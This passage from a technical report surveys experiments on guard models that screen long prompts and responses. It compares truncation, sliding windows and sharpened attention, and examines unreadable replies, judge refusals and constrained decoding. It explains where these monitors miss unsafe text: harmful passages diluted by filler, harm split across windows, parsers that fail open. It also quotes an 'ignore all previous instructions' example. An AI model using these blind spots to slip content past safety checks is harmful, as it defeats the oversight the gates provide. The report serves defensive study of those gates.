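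A comparison between two encoders, both given long reference examples, is somewhat fairer. MiniLM scored 0.89 using only the first 256 tokens of each prompt, and a newer encoder scored 0.85 using the complete prompts. The encoders also differ in other ways, so the 0.04 gap is weak evidence that less text is better, but the result suggests that truncating these prompts did little harm.

The same 256-token cut does more damage when the verdict depends on a particular part of the input. Ronchetti also used HaluBench, a benchmark where each input contains a passage followed by a question and an answer. The guard must decide whether the passage supports the answer. The cut removed the question and answer from more than 60% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens long, and from every longer one. On the longer inputs the encoder scored between 0.46 and 0.50, no better than guessing.

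But it scored only about 0.52 on short inputs, which weren't cut, so the cut can't be the whole explanation. Ronchetti argues that an encoder of this kind can't check whether an answer agrees with a passage. A wrong answer is usually about the same subject as a right one, so the encoder has trouble telling them apart.

Head-and-tail sampling would have kept the answer at the end of each input, but it could still have dropped the one sentence in the passage that contradicts the answer. A guard model cannot detect a contradiction unless its input includes both statements.

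So a sample can be enough when the harm is spread through the text, but not when the verdict depends on comparing distant parts. Developers can check whether sampling is enough for them by repeating Ronchetti's test on their own labelled texts, scoring the first, middle and last chunks separately. If all three give similar results, sampling loses little on those texts.

### The missing test of head-and-tail sampling

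No published experiment seems to have put head-and-tail sampling into a safety gate and counted what it misses.

The closest experiment is on another task. *DeepLearningBrasil@LT-EDI-2023* (2023) describes a system that looks for signs of depression in social media posts. About 7.6% of the posts were longer than the model's 512-token limit. The system's developers tried keeping only the beginning, only the end, and three combinations of the two, and concluded that the best split may depend on the dataset. Such posts are probably more like film reviews than like the holiday page.

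Work on prompt-injection detectors uses truncation without testing it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluates 14 detectors, each run as its developers recommend, with overlong inputs truncated for ten and split into windows for the other four. The detectors differ in many other respects, so comparing their scores can't show how much truncation reduced detection. One developer's instructions carelessly cut the whole prompt at 512 tokens, which removes the marker that tells the model to start its answer, so the researchers shortened only the text inside the template.

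The evidence on full reads also has gaps, mostly because the long texts are artificial. A request for help with a crime in the middle of an encyclopedia article is an abrupt change of subject, and a real unsafe passage may fit its surroundings better. A better fit doesn't necessarily make the passage harder to find, since Chen and colleagues measured recall two to four points higher with filler on the same subject as the passage than with random filler.

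The labels are a bigger worry, because a text counts as unsafe if the inserted passage was unsafe on its own, even if it is one rude comment in 32,768 words. Some of the recorded misses could be reasonable judgments about the text as a whole. Chen and colleagues say that future work should use naturally occurring long texts. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's lists of unrelated sentences are no more natural. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents another guard model, describes a test with texts of up to 32,000 tokens, also made by modifying harmless documents.

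The largest guard model that Chen and colleagues tested has 20 billion parameters, and it held up best on the longest texts. A gate built on a much larger general model might hold up even better, but these experiments don't measure that.

A direct test of head-and-tail sampling would take little new work, because Chen and colleagues have put their data and code online. The only change would be to shorten each text to its first and last 2,000 tokens before the guard model reads it. At 16,384 words, three of the five positions lie in the part that the program drops, so recall there should fall to about the rate at which the guard model flags harmless filler. It is unclear how much recall would rise for passages at the two ends if the guard model read 4,000 tokens instead of about 22,000.

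## Experiments on judging long text in windows

A gate can avoid dropping text or burying an unsafe passage by splitting the text into windows and blocking all of it if any window looks unsafe. A 100-word instruction makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word text but about a fifth of a 512-word window, so the surrounding words should dilute it much less.

### HaloGuard's sliding window

*HaloGuard 1.0*, published in July 2026, proposes this rule for its prompt-checking model. In the paper's example, each window is 4,096 tokens long and starts 2,048 tokens after the previous one, so consecutive windows overlap by half. On the 10,000-token holiday page, the windows would start at tokens 0, 2,048, 4,096 and 6,144, and the fourth would reach the end. The guard model would therefore run four times instead of once, and it would read about 16,100 tokens in total because the overlapping parts are read twice.

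The paper also mentions 1,024-token windows with a stride of 512, which would take 19 passes. This setting may still be better, because the developers trained the model on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens and a 4,096-token window is more than three times that length. The paper reports no measurements for either setting.

The developers intend the sliding window mainly for background monitoring, while a faster check of a single window decides whether to let the prompt through. Background monitoring can uncover abuse but may be too late to prevent it. On the holiday page, the agent could have sent the chat history before the guard model reached the window with the hidden instruction. A gate that blocks has to wait until every window has been checked, although it can check them in parallel.

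### How window size changes the result

Chen and colleagues tested the any-window rule on six guard models, using their Wikipedia-padded texts. Their version, Chunked Detection, cuts each text into non-overlapping windows of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words. The table shows average percentages for texts of 32,768 words. F1 again combines unsafe recall with precision.

| What the guard model reads | Windows | F1 | False-alarm rate | Unsafe recall |
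|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full text | 1 | 40 | 16 | 29 |
| 512-word windows | 64 | 78 | 35 | about 79 |
| 256-word windows | 128 | 78 | 45 | about 85 |
| 128-word windows | 256 | 77 | 58 | about 90 |
| 64-word windows | 512 | 76 | 75 | about 95 |

(The recall figures for windows are calculated from the other two rates and the test's mix of 2,200 unsafe and 1,600 safe texts at each length.)

Every window size nearly doubles F1, and F1 is similar across sizes even though the false-alarm rate ranges from 35% to 75%. The test has more unsafe than safe texts, so false alarms lower precision only modestly. The smallest windows catch 95% of unsafe texts largely because they flag most texts, safe or unsafe.

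Subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall, as in the earlier calculation, gives 13 points for the full text, 44 for 512-word windows and 20 for 64-word windows. The largest windows do best by this measure, and windows of 1,000 or 2,000 words, which the researchers didn't test, might do even better.

Splitting short texts doesn't help. For 256-word texts, judging the whole text gave an F1 of 82.7%, and the four window sizes gave between 81.5% and 81.9%. Cutting these texts into 64-word pieces also raised the false-alarm rate from 14% to 22%.

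### Choosing the window by length

Since the best setting depends on length, Chen and colleagues added a routing table for each guard model. The table lists the setting with the highest F1 for each of eight text lengths, separately for prompts and responses. One option is not to split the text. The researchers filled in the tables using 70% of the labelled passages and tested them on the rest.

The program first runs the guard model on the full text. If the output is "unsafe", the gate blocks the text. Otherwise the program looks up the setting in the table and, if the setting requires it, runs the guard model on each window. Averaged over all lengths, this raised F1 from 65% to 82%, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 17% to 29%.

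Most of the improvement came from the windows. Across five benchmarks, a single fixed setting raised the average score from 61.8 to 82.2, and the complete routing procedure raised it to 83.6, so a developer could skip the routing table and lose only 1.4 points on average.

Choosing by F1 may also select the wrong window size. On the longest texts, 256-word windows average 0.6 points higher F1 than 512-word windows across the six models, but their false-alarm rate is 10 points higher. It would be safer to set an acceptable false-alarm rate, then choose the setting with the highest recall within that limit.

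### Other texts and a cheaper method

Chen and colleagues also tested a method that leaves the text whole and changes how the guard model reads it. The method sharpens up to 10% of the attention heads, those that most consistently favor the unsafe passage, by dividing their relevance scores by a temperature $\tau$ below 1:

$$\text{weight of token } j \;\propto\; e^{s_j/\tau}$$

In the earlier example, a 100-token passage sat among 40,000 filler tokens. Each passage token had 100 times the weight of a filler token, so the passage received 20% of the attention. With $\tau = 0.5$, the ratio becomes 100², or 10,000, and the passage's share rises to 96%. Real gains are smaller, partly because some filler tokens also have high scores and gain weight.

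The next table compares the two methods, both with routing, and gives scores in percent, averaged over six models. MSJ and NINJA are collections of long attack prompts. The next two tests consist of model responses padded with Wikipedia text, and the last three use the original passages with different filler.

| Test | Measure | Full text | Windows | Sharpened attention |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
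| Main test | F1 | 65 | 82 | 76 |
| MSJ | Recall | 74 | 100 | 80 |
| NINJA | Recall | 65 | 81 | 75 |
| Qwen3G-long | F1 | 52 | 78 | 71 |
| RShield-long | F1 | 54 | 76 | 69 |
| Chat filler | F1 | 47 | 71 | 59 |
| Code filler | F1 | 68 | 80 | 77 |
| Chinese filler | F1 | 57 | 74 | 68 |

Neither attack collection contains safe texts, so a gate that blocked everything would also score 100%. The perfect score on MSJ therefore doesn't show that the gate can tell attacks from safe texts.

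On the two response tests, which do contain safe texts, using windows raised the false-alarm rate from 26% to 32% on Qwen3G-long but lowered it slightly on RShield-long, from 25% to 24%. The fall is surprising because the routing procedure never withdraws an "unsafe" verdict from the full read. The evaluators probably counted unreadable replies to safe texts as false alarms, so a false alarm would disappear if the guard model's reply to the full text was unreadable but its replies to the windows were all "safe".

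The gains differ between models. Over the first five tests in the table, windows raised the scores of both Nemotron 8B models by an average of 40 points and Llama Guard 3's by 26. PolyGuard, which already handled long text well, lost 0.1 points on average. Its F1 rose by two points on the main test but fell on both response tests. Qwen3Guard gained 1.8 points on average, but its scores on the response tests didn't change, which suggests that its routing table left long responses unsplit. Some models have little to gain, so a developer should measure a guard model's recall on long text before adding windows.

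Sharpened attention gained an average of 12.6 points on those five tests, compared with 21.8 for windows. It also raised fewer false alarms, 22% on the main test compared with 29% for windows. Including the initial full read, it processed 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as a single full read, while windows processed up to 2.9 times as many on the longest texts.

However, sharpening requires access to the model's internals. A developer has to use labelled texts to find the right attention heads and then alter the attention calculation, which isn't possible with a hosted model that only returns replies. Splitting text into windows works with any guard model. It also performed better on texts of 32,768 words, where the best window size reached an F1 of 78%, compared with 56% for the best sharpening setting.

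### Combining scores instead of verdicts

A gate that blocks whenever any one window is flagged can block a harmless text because of a single mistake. If the guard model returns scores, the program can combine them in other ways.

Ronchetti averaged the two highest scores. Suppose a gate blocks at 0.7. A page whose top two windows score 0.9 and 0.2 averages 0.55, so it passes, whereas the any-window rule would block it. If the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.6, the average is 0.75 and the gate blocks the page. A high score in one window therefore needs some support from a second window, but the second score can be below the threshold.

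The drawback is that a hidden instruction may lie in only one window. Overlapping the windows reduces this risk. In Ronchetti's language-model branch, the model reads the whole prompt once, and the guard scores the model's internal state at every 256th token. Each state depends on all the text up to that point, so a harmful passage can affect several later scores.

On long prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset, this raised the branch's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.83 without extra passes through the language model. Taking only the highest score gave 0.815, and averaging two gave 0.828. That difference is small compared with the result's 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.86. AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms averaging would prevent at a particular threshold.

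Judging the prompts in windows raised the newer encoder's AUROC only from 0.847 to 0.853, which was still below MiniLM's score from the beginnings of the same prompts.

Another option is to average within windows and then take the highest average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this design for a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal states of the model it protects. The Google DeepMind team found that an earlier design, which took a weighted average over all tokens, raised too many false alarms on long text. One replacement calculates a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest. This reduces the influence of a single stray token while still allowing one harmful sentence to trigger the probe.

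### Harm and context that cross windows

Some texts are harmful only when a reader combines parts that are harmless by themselves. If those parts never appear in the same window, a guard model can judge every window correctly and the gate will still pass the text. *HaloGuard 1.0* presents its sliding window as a defense against harm spread across a text, but the defense works only if at least one window looks unsafe by itself. Overlap between windows helps when the parts are close together.

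Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a gate was harder to defeat when it judged responses together with their prompts than when it judged them separately. Context also mattered in Ronchetti's test of unsupported answers, which involved no attack. The answer comes last, so states taken before it can't show whether the passage supports it. Scoring in windows lowered the language-model branch's AUROC on long inputs from 0.61 to 0.56.

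The program can add the user's request or the document's title to every window, which helps when the missing part is short and easy to identify. It can also have the guard model read the full text as well as the windows, as Chen and colleagues do. The model might then connect distant parts, though its recall on very long text may be poor.

Missing context can make safe text look unsafe too. A security article might explain prompt injection and then quote an order to ignore all previous instructions. If the explanation is in one window and the quotation in the next, the second window looks like an attack. The same can happen when a character in a novel makes a threat or a critic quotes a racist speech.

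Such material is difficult for guard models even when it isn't split into windows. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes harmless prompts about journalism, history and law as hard cases because they share vocabulary with harmful requests. Its developers reviewed disputed verdicts and attributed only 3% of the apparent false alarms to errors in the benchmark's labels. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) also reports that false alarms caused by keywords are most common in harmless exchanges. Its remedy is to penalize a probe during training for giving inconsistent scores to different windows of a harmless exchange.

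The false-alarm rates that Chen and colleagues measured probably understate this problem. The labelled passages come from benchmarks whose prompts and responses average less than 300 words, so many can fit in a 512-word window with their context. A long novel or court judgment has many more places where a window boundary could separate a quotation from its explanation.

Checking a growing text instead of separate windows preserves the earlier context. *SentGuard* (2026) evaluates guard models this way, running them on each new sentence of a response together with everything before it. A check made right after a quotation would include the text that introduces it, but not any criticism that follows. The evaluation counts a safe response as a false alarm if any check flags it, which is stricter than judging only the finished response.

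### Truncation, a full read and windows compared

The table compares the three methods on a text of 32,768 words, or about 44,000 tokens. The measured rates are averages across the six guard models above.

| | Truncation (first and last 2,000 tokens) | Full read | 512-word windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the guard model sees | About 9% of the text | All of it at once | All of it, in 64 separate pieces |
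| Cost | One short call | One long call | 64 short calls, each repeating the instructions |
| Unsafe recall | Not measured | 29% | About 79% |
| False-alarm rate | Not measured | 16% | 35% |
| Remaining blind spot | Anything in the middle | Short passages among much harmless text | Harm or context split between windows |

Judging a text in windows takes less compute than you might expect from the number of calls. In a standard transformer, splitting the text into 64 windows requires about one sixty-fourth as many token comparisons as one full read, not counting the instructions repeated in each call. Those instructions can still add a lot of compute if the policy is long and the windows are short.

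False alarms may be the greater drawback of windows. Suppose 1% of 100,000 long texts are unsafe. At the measured rates, switching from a full read to windows would catch about 500 more unsafe texts and block about 19,000 more safe ones. If the gate blocks whatever it flags, the switch is worthwhile only when a miss is nearly 40 times as harmful as a false block. If 10% of the texts are unsafe, that threshold falls to about three and a half times.

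A gate can reduce these false alarms by checking flagged windows a second time. A larger model could read the flagged window with its neighbors, or with the full text if it fits, and might recognize that the flagged passage in the security article is a quotation. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar two-stage arrangement for conversations. In one version, the first classifier sent about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second one. Their final system, which also uses two stages, flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Kramár and colleagues sent the 8% of prompts on which their probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide.

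## Experiments on unreadable replies

A guard model may read all of a long text and still reply without a verdict. Chen and colleagues buried short labelled passages in Wikipedia text and counted the replies that their program couldn't parse. On texts of 32,768 words, 11 of the 15 guard configurations gave unreadable replies at most 0.3% of the time. The rates for the other four were 39.7% for WildGuard, 36.0% for version 3 of Nemotron's 8B model, 7.5% for version 2, and 6.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard.

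Long replies don't explain the difference. GuardReasoner-8B writes out its reasons before its verdict, but only 0.3% of its replies were unreadable. For Nemotron's 4B reasoning model, the figure was 0.03%, or about one text in 3,800. WildGuard, which did worst, writes only a few short labels.

### How the study scored them

The researchers scored every unreadable reply as an error, counting it as "safe" if the text was unsafe and "unsafe" if the text was safe. No gate can work like this, because the rule requires already having the correct label for the text.

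Let $c$ be the share of unsafe texts that the guard model calls unsafe in a readable reply, and $u$ the share for which its reply is unreadable. Let $a$ and $w$ be the same shares for safe texts.

| | Unsafe recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open gate | $c$ | $a$ |
| Fail-closed gate | $c + u$ | $a + w$ |
| Chen and colleagues' scoring | $c$ | $a + w$ |

The published figures therefore combine the lower recall of a fail-open gate with the higher false-alarm rate of a fail-closed one. This scoring is a reasonable way to penalize a model that ignores the required reply format, but the resulting figures don't describe any gate a developer could build.

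The paper gives one share of unreadable replies per configuration, for safe and unsafe texts combined. That share and the number of texts at this length, 2,200 unsafe and 1,600 safe, are enough to calculate limits on what a fail-closed gate would catch. All figures are percentages.

| Guard model | Unreadable replies | Recall, failing open | Recall, failing closed | False alarms, failing closed |
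|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard-7B | 39.7 | 0.1 | 37 to 69 | 43 |
| Nemotron V3 8B | 36.0 | 17 | 46 to 79 | 46 |
| Nemotron V2 8B | 7.5 | 25 | 27 to 38 | 15 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 6.5 | 69 | 69 to 80 | 20 |

The lower limits assume that as many unreadable replies as possible were for safe texts. This is probably close to the truth for WildGuard, which answered "unsafe" for only 2 of the 2,200 unsafe texts and so is unlikely to have given that answer for many safe ones. If so, a fail-closed gate built on WildGuard would block about 37% of unsafe texts and 43% of safe ones, which is no better than blocking at random. WildGuard's unreadable replies on this test seem to be caused by the length of the text rather than by harmful content.

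The default for unreadable replies may matter more for gpt-oss-safeguard. Its recall fell from 79% to 69% when the length of the texts increased from 16,384 to 32,768 words. If nearly all of its unreadable replies were to unsafe texts, they could account for the whole drop, which a fail-closed gate would then have avoided.

Scoring unreadable replies both ways would show how much they could affect a test's results. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) does this for language models that judge solutions to maths problems. A judge that uses up its token budget while thinking gives no verdict, so a solution can fall short of a majority even though no judge rejected it. The study counts these cases and recalculates its results as if each had been an approval. The difference between the two results is an upper limit on the effect of the budget. Tests of guard models could similarly report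 unreadable replies separately for safe and unsafe texts.

### A broken reply and a wrong one

YuFeng-XGuard-8B had a much worse failure rate on MSJ, one of the collections of long attack prompts in the windows experiments. MSJ has 320 prompts, all unsafe. The model flagged 34 of them (10.6%), gave invalid replies to 282 (88.1%) and called the other 4 safe. Given the same replies, a fail-open gate would have a recall of 10.6%, while a fail-closed gate would block 316 prompts, or nearly 99%.

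Chen and colleagues attribute the invalid replies to the prompts, since the text a guard model judges can influence what it writes. On the Wikipedia texts of 32,768 words, only 0.2% of the same model's replies were invalid, so the rate on one kind of text may not predict the rate on another. When the gate split the MSJ prompts into windows, recall rose to 100%. The model gave a readable "unsafe" on at least one window of every prompt it had previously missed, so the parser's default no longer affected the result.

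The collection contains no safe texts, so the 99% doesn't measure how often failing closed would block users' long, harmless prompts in a similar format.

Llama Guard 3, by contrast, gave only parseable replies at 32,768 words, but it called 85.5% of the unsafe texts (1,881) safe. A fail-closed parser catches none of these misses, because it rejects only replies it can't parse. ShieldGemma-9B called all 3,800 texts of this length safe, always in the correct format.

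At this length, the 15 configurations missed an average of 77% of unsafe texts. Even if every unreadable reply had been to an unsafe text, failing closed would have lowered that figure by only about 10 percentage points, because at least 86% of the misses were readable replies that wrongly called the text safe.

A fault in the program that runs a classifier can also produce a score that is readable but wrong. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested four classifiers on data that included 300 long texts, each with a harmful passage inside harmless text. The test program kept only the first 1,000 characters of each text. In 200 of the long texts the harmful passage came after that point, so the classifiers scored only harmless text.

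### Refusals to judge

General models are trained to decline harmful requests, and some of them also decline to classify harmful text. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) measured how often four open-weight models refuse harmful requests in English and Somali. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge, labelled 800 responses as refused, complied or unclear.

The judge had a JSON-only output schema and ran at temperature 0. It still declined 34 of the 800 classifications (4.25%), and the service marked each with a stop reason of "refusal". Four other calls failed because of temporary faults but succeeded on a retry. A gate that reads the stop reason can distinguish a refusal from a temporary fault, and needn't apply the same default to both.

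Dahir labelled the 34 cases by hand. The tested model had refused in 14, given an unclear response in 17, and complied with the harmful request in 3. Complying responses were only slightly more common here (9%) than among the cases the judge classified (6%). All the requests were harmful, so the judge was probably reacting to the request and not to the response. A gate that checked responses and blocked these 34 would have stopped 3 harmful responses and 31 that gave no harmful help.

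*AfriGuard* (2026) is a collection of prompts in ten African languages, with English translations. It includes safe prompts as well as unsafe ones, so it can show whether refusals are a sign of harm. In its preliminary study, three commercial models judged other models' responses to these prompts. The researchers retried each blocked judgment up to three times. The table gives the percentage of judgments that still failed.

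| Judge | English, safe | English, unsafe | African languages, safe | African languages, unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.4 | 62.9 | 10.8 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 36.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Failure rates varied widely between models. Fable 5 failed on most unsafe prompts, so often that the researchers stopped its run early to save money, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 2 of about 3,500 judgments. Rates also varied by language. Gemini failed on unsafe prompts seven times as often in the African languages as in English.

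For Fable 5 and Gemini, a failed judgment is evidence that the prompt is unsafe. The earlier calculation assumed that 20% of unsafe texts and 1% of safe ones get unreadable replies, so an unreadable reply raised the probability of harm from 1% to 17%. With Fable 5's failure rates, the probability rises to about 16% in English but only to 6% in African languages, because more judgments on safe prompts fail there. Gemini's failures are even stronger evidence, since none of its 1,646 judgments on safe prompts failed.

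These failures also lasted through three retries, so asking the same model again is unlikely to help. A second model might help, since a gate that sent Fable 5's refusals to GPT-5.6 Sol would nearly always get a verdict. That verdict could still be wrong, though human reviewers in three of the languages agreed with 87% to 96% of the labels from *AfriGuard*'s language-model judge.

Not every judge fails this often. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) analyses how models refuse requests in 14 categories of harm, and its judge classified at least 198 of 200 responses from each of five OpenAI model configurations. All three studies used general models to grade responses. Grading requires a longer answer than the single word many gates ask for, so a gate's failure rate could differ.

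### Reasoning that runs out of tokens

Leong asked three reasoning models to score texts for safety under different output limits, to measure how often they reached the limit before giving a verdict. With a limit of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned 0 valid scores out of 100. The program gave every empty reply a default score, so the failure looked like an ordinary result.

o3 returned valid scores more often as the token limit rose. The rate reached 50% at 46 tokens for simple benign texts and at 117 tokens for harmful texts with extra material appended. At a limit of 80 tokens, o3 would score most of these benign texts but fail to score most of the harmful ones. A developer who tested that limit only on benign text could conclude that it was high enough.

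The harmful texts also differed in length and wording, so harm itself may not have lengthened o3's reasoning. Leong measured this difference only on o3 and later corrected the second figure, which was originally 154 tokens. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may need more or fewer tokens. Whatever the exact numbers, the practical advice is to treat an empty reply as a failed check and to test the output limit on harmful text too.

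When the limit can't be raised, a program can force the model to answer. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) does this by adding an end-of-thinking marker and the words "Final Answer:", then letting the model continue. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a version that counts thinking tokens during generation and, when they reach the budget, sets the score of every token except the end-of-thinking marker to minus infinity. Both papers use the technique mainly on maths problems, where an answer forced too early may be wrong.

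Guard models may lose less from answering early. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained guard models on versions of a dataset in which DeepSeek-R1 had shortened the reasoning. Reasoning longer than one sentence brought no significant benefit on safety benchmarks.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) suggests why. A simple classifier trained to read a guard model's verdict from its internal state at the end of the reasoning could also read it from states before the model had written its reasons. Separately, a small classifier that doesn't reason performed about as well as a much larger reasoning model. The paper notes that its benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, so the results are weaker evidence for difficult cases.

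A guard model can also be trained to reason without writing its reasoning out. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) replaced the written reasoning with 32 special tokens that the model reads in a single pass. The model then writes only a short decision and a JSON object. Each text took about 0.5 seconds instead of 9.8, and F1 was higher than the original model's in six of nine comparisons. The JSON object can still be invalid, but there is no long chain of reasoning for an output limit to cut off.

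The order of the reply also affects whether a program can read it. The guard model in *SentGuard* writes its answer first and then its evidence, each in its own pair of tags. If a length limit cuts off the reply during the evidence, a program can still read the answer. A JSON object with the answer first is less robust, because a strict parser rejects the whole object when the closing bracket is missing.

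### Replies that ignore the format

Format errors are harder to measure, because one parser may reject a reply that another accepts. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) examines invalid replies in a related task, where models assign security threats to the categories of a scheme called STRIDE. Smaller models gave invalid replies more often, as did models prompted without the chat template, the fixed layout that their developers used in training. A developer who writes a guard model's prompt by hand could therefore cause unreadable replies by leaving out the template.

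The researchers accepted replies with extra explanation as long as they contained one clear label. They rejected replies that used a label outside the allowed set, didn't settle on a single label, or gave an explanation that contradicted the label. A typical parser would accept a contradictory reply because it extracts the label and ignores the rest. If a guard model writes "safe" and then describes a hidden instruction, most of the programs in this report would pass the text.

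Parser rules can also affect published scores. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* page reports a false-alarm rate of 44% on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive caution. The library treats unreadable replies as unsafe, so any unreadable replies to harmless prompts are presumably included in that 44%. Its `parse_failure` flag would let the testers separate these from harmless prompts that the model actually judged unsafe.

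### Reading probabilities instead of words

A program that compares the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" instead of parsing a written reply has to compare them at the position where the verdict belongs. For *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), researchers read Llama Guard 3's verdict after the two line breaks that precede it, and WildGuard's after the words "Harmful request:". WildGuard's first token isn't its verdict, and the labels have almost none of the probability at that position.

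A program that makes this mistake still gets a number. Suppose "unsafe" has a probability of 0.0003 and "safe" has 0.0001. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

$$\frac{0.0003}{0.0003 + 0.0001} = 75\%$$

which looks like a fairly confident verdict, although the model would almost certainly have written something else. To catch such cases, the researchers also recorded the sum of the two probabilities. When it wasn't close to 1, they treated the reading as a format failure and not as a result.

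*AfriGuard* reports a similar mismatch. It compared the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as the next word, but one of its models, trained on structured answers, kept starting its replies with an opening tag, whatever the prompt asked for. The comparison still produced a label for every text.

No published study seems to have directly measured how this method affects a guard model's accuracy. For Llama Guard 3, comparing the two labels at the usual 50% threshold should change little, because its written replies were already valid. But a score lets the developer lower the threshold for long texts, which isn't possible with a written "safe".

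### Forcing a valid label

*Constrained decoding* guarantees the form of a reply while the model is writing it. Before each token, the program works out which tokens would keep the reply valid and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity. A strict schema applies the same idea to a whole JSON object. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the probability of an allowed token $v$ becomes

$$P'(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{k \in A} P(k)}$$

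This prevents stray text, missing brackets and labels that aren't on the list. Dahir's experiment shows that it doesn't necessarily prevent refusals, and a length limit can still cut the object short.

Restricting the model's output to the two labels can also hide a failure. Suppose a guard model reads a harmful text and gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 98%, "safe" 1.5% and "unsafe" 0.5%. Without the constraint, the model writes the refusal, the parser finds no verdict, and a fail-closed gate blocks the text. With the constraint, "safe" rises to 75% and "unsafe" to 25%, so the model writes "safe", the parser accepts it, and the gate passes the text. STORM's parser makes a similar error after the reply has arrived, because it approves anything that doesn't start with "No".

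The numbers are invented, and in practice "unsafe" might well be the more likely of the two labels. Measurements of how often a forced label is right, compared with the verdict a fail-closed gate would have supplied, appear to be missing from the literature, for constrained decoding and strict schemas alike. Until someone makes them, a developer can keep the failure visible by checking the original probabilities first:

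```
1  s, u = original probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe"
2  if s + u < 0.9:           return "unreadable"
3  if u / (s + u) > 0.5:     return "unsafe"
4  return "safe"
```

In the example, $s + u$ is 0.02, so line 2 reports an unreadable reply and the gate can apply its default. The 0.9 threshold is arbitrary, and a developer would have to set it using labelled texts. Llama Guard 3's wrong verdicts on long text would probably pass this check, because a model that reliably writes one of the two labels must assign nearly all of the probability to those labels.

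Hosted models often don't return these probabilities. In that case, the schema can include a third label for texts the model can't or won't judge. *SentGuard*'s format uses "safe", "unsafe" and "uncertain". The model may not use the third label when it should, but without it the model has no valid way to decline.
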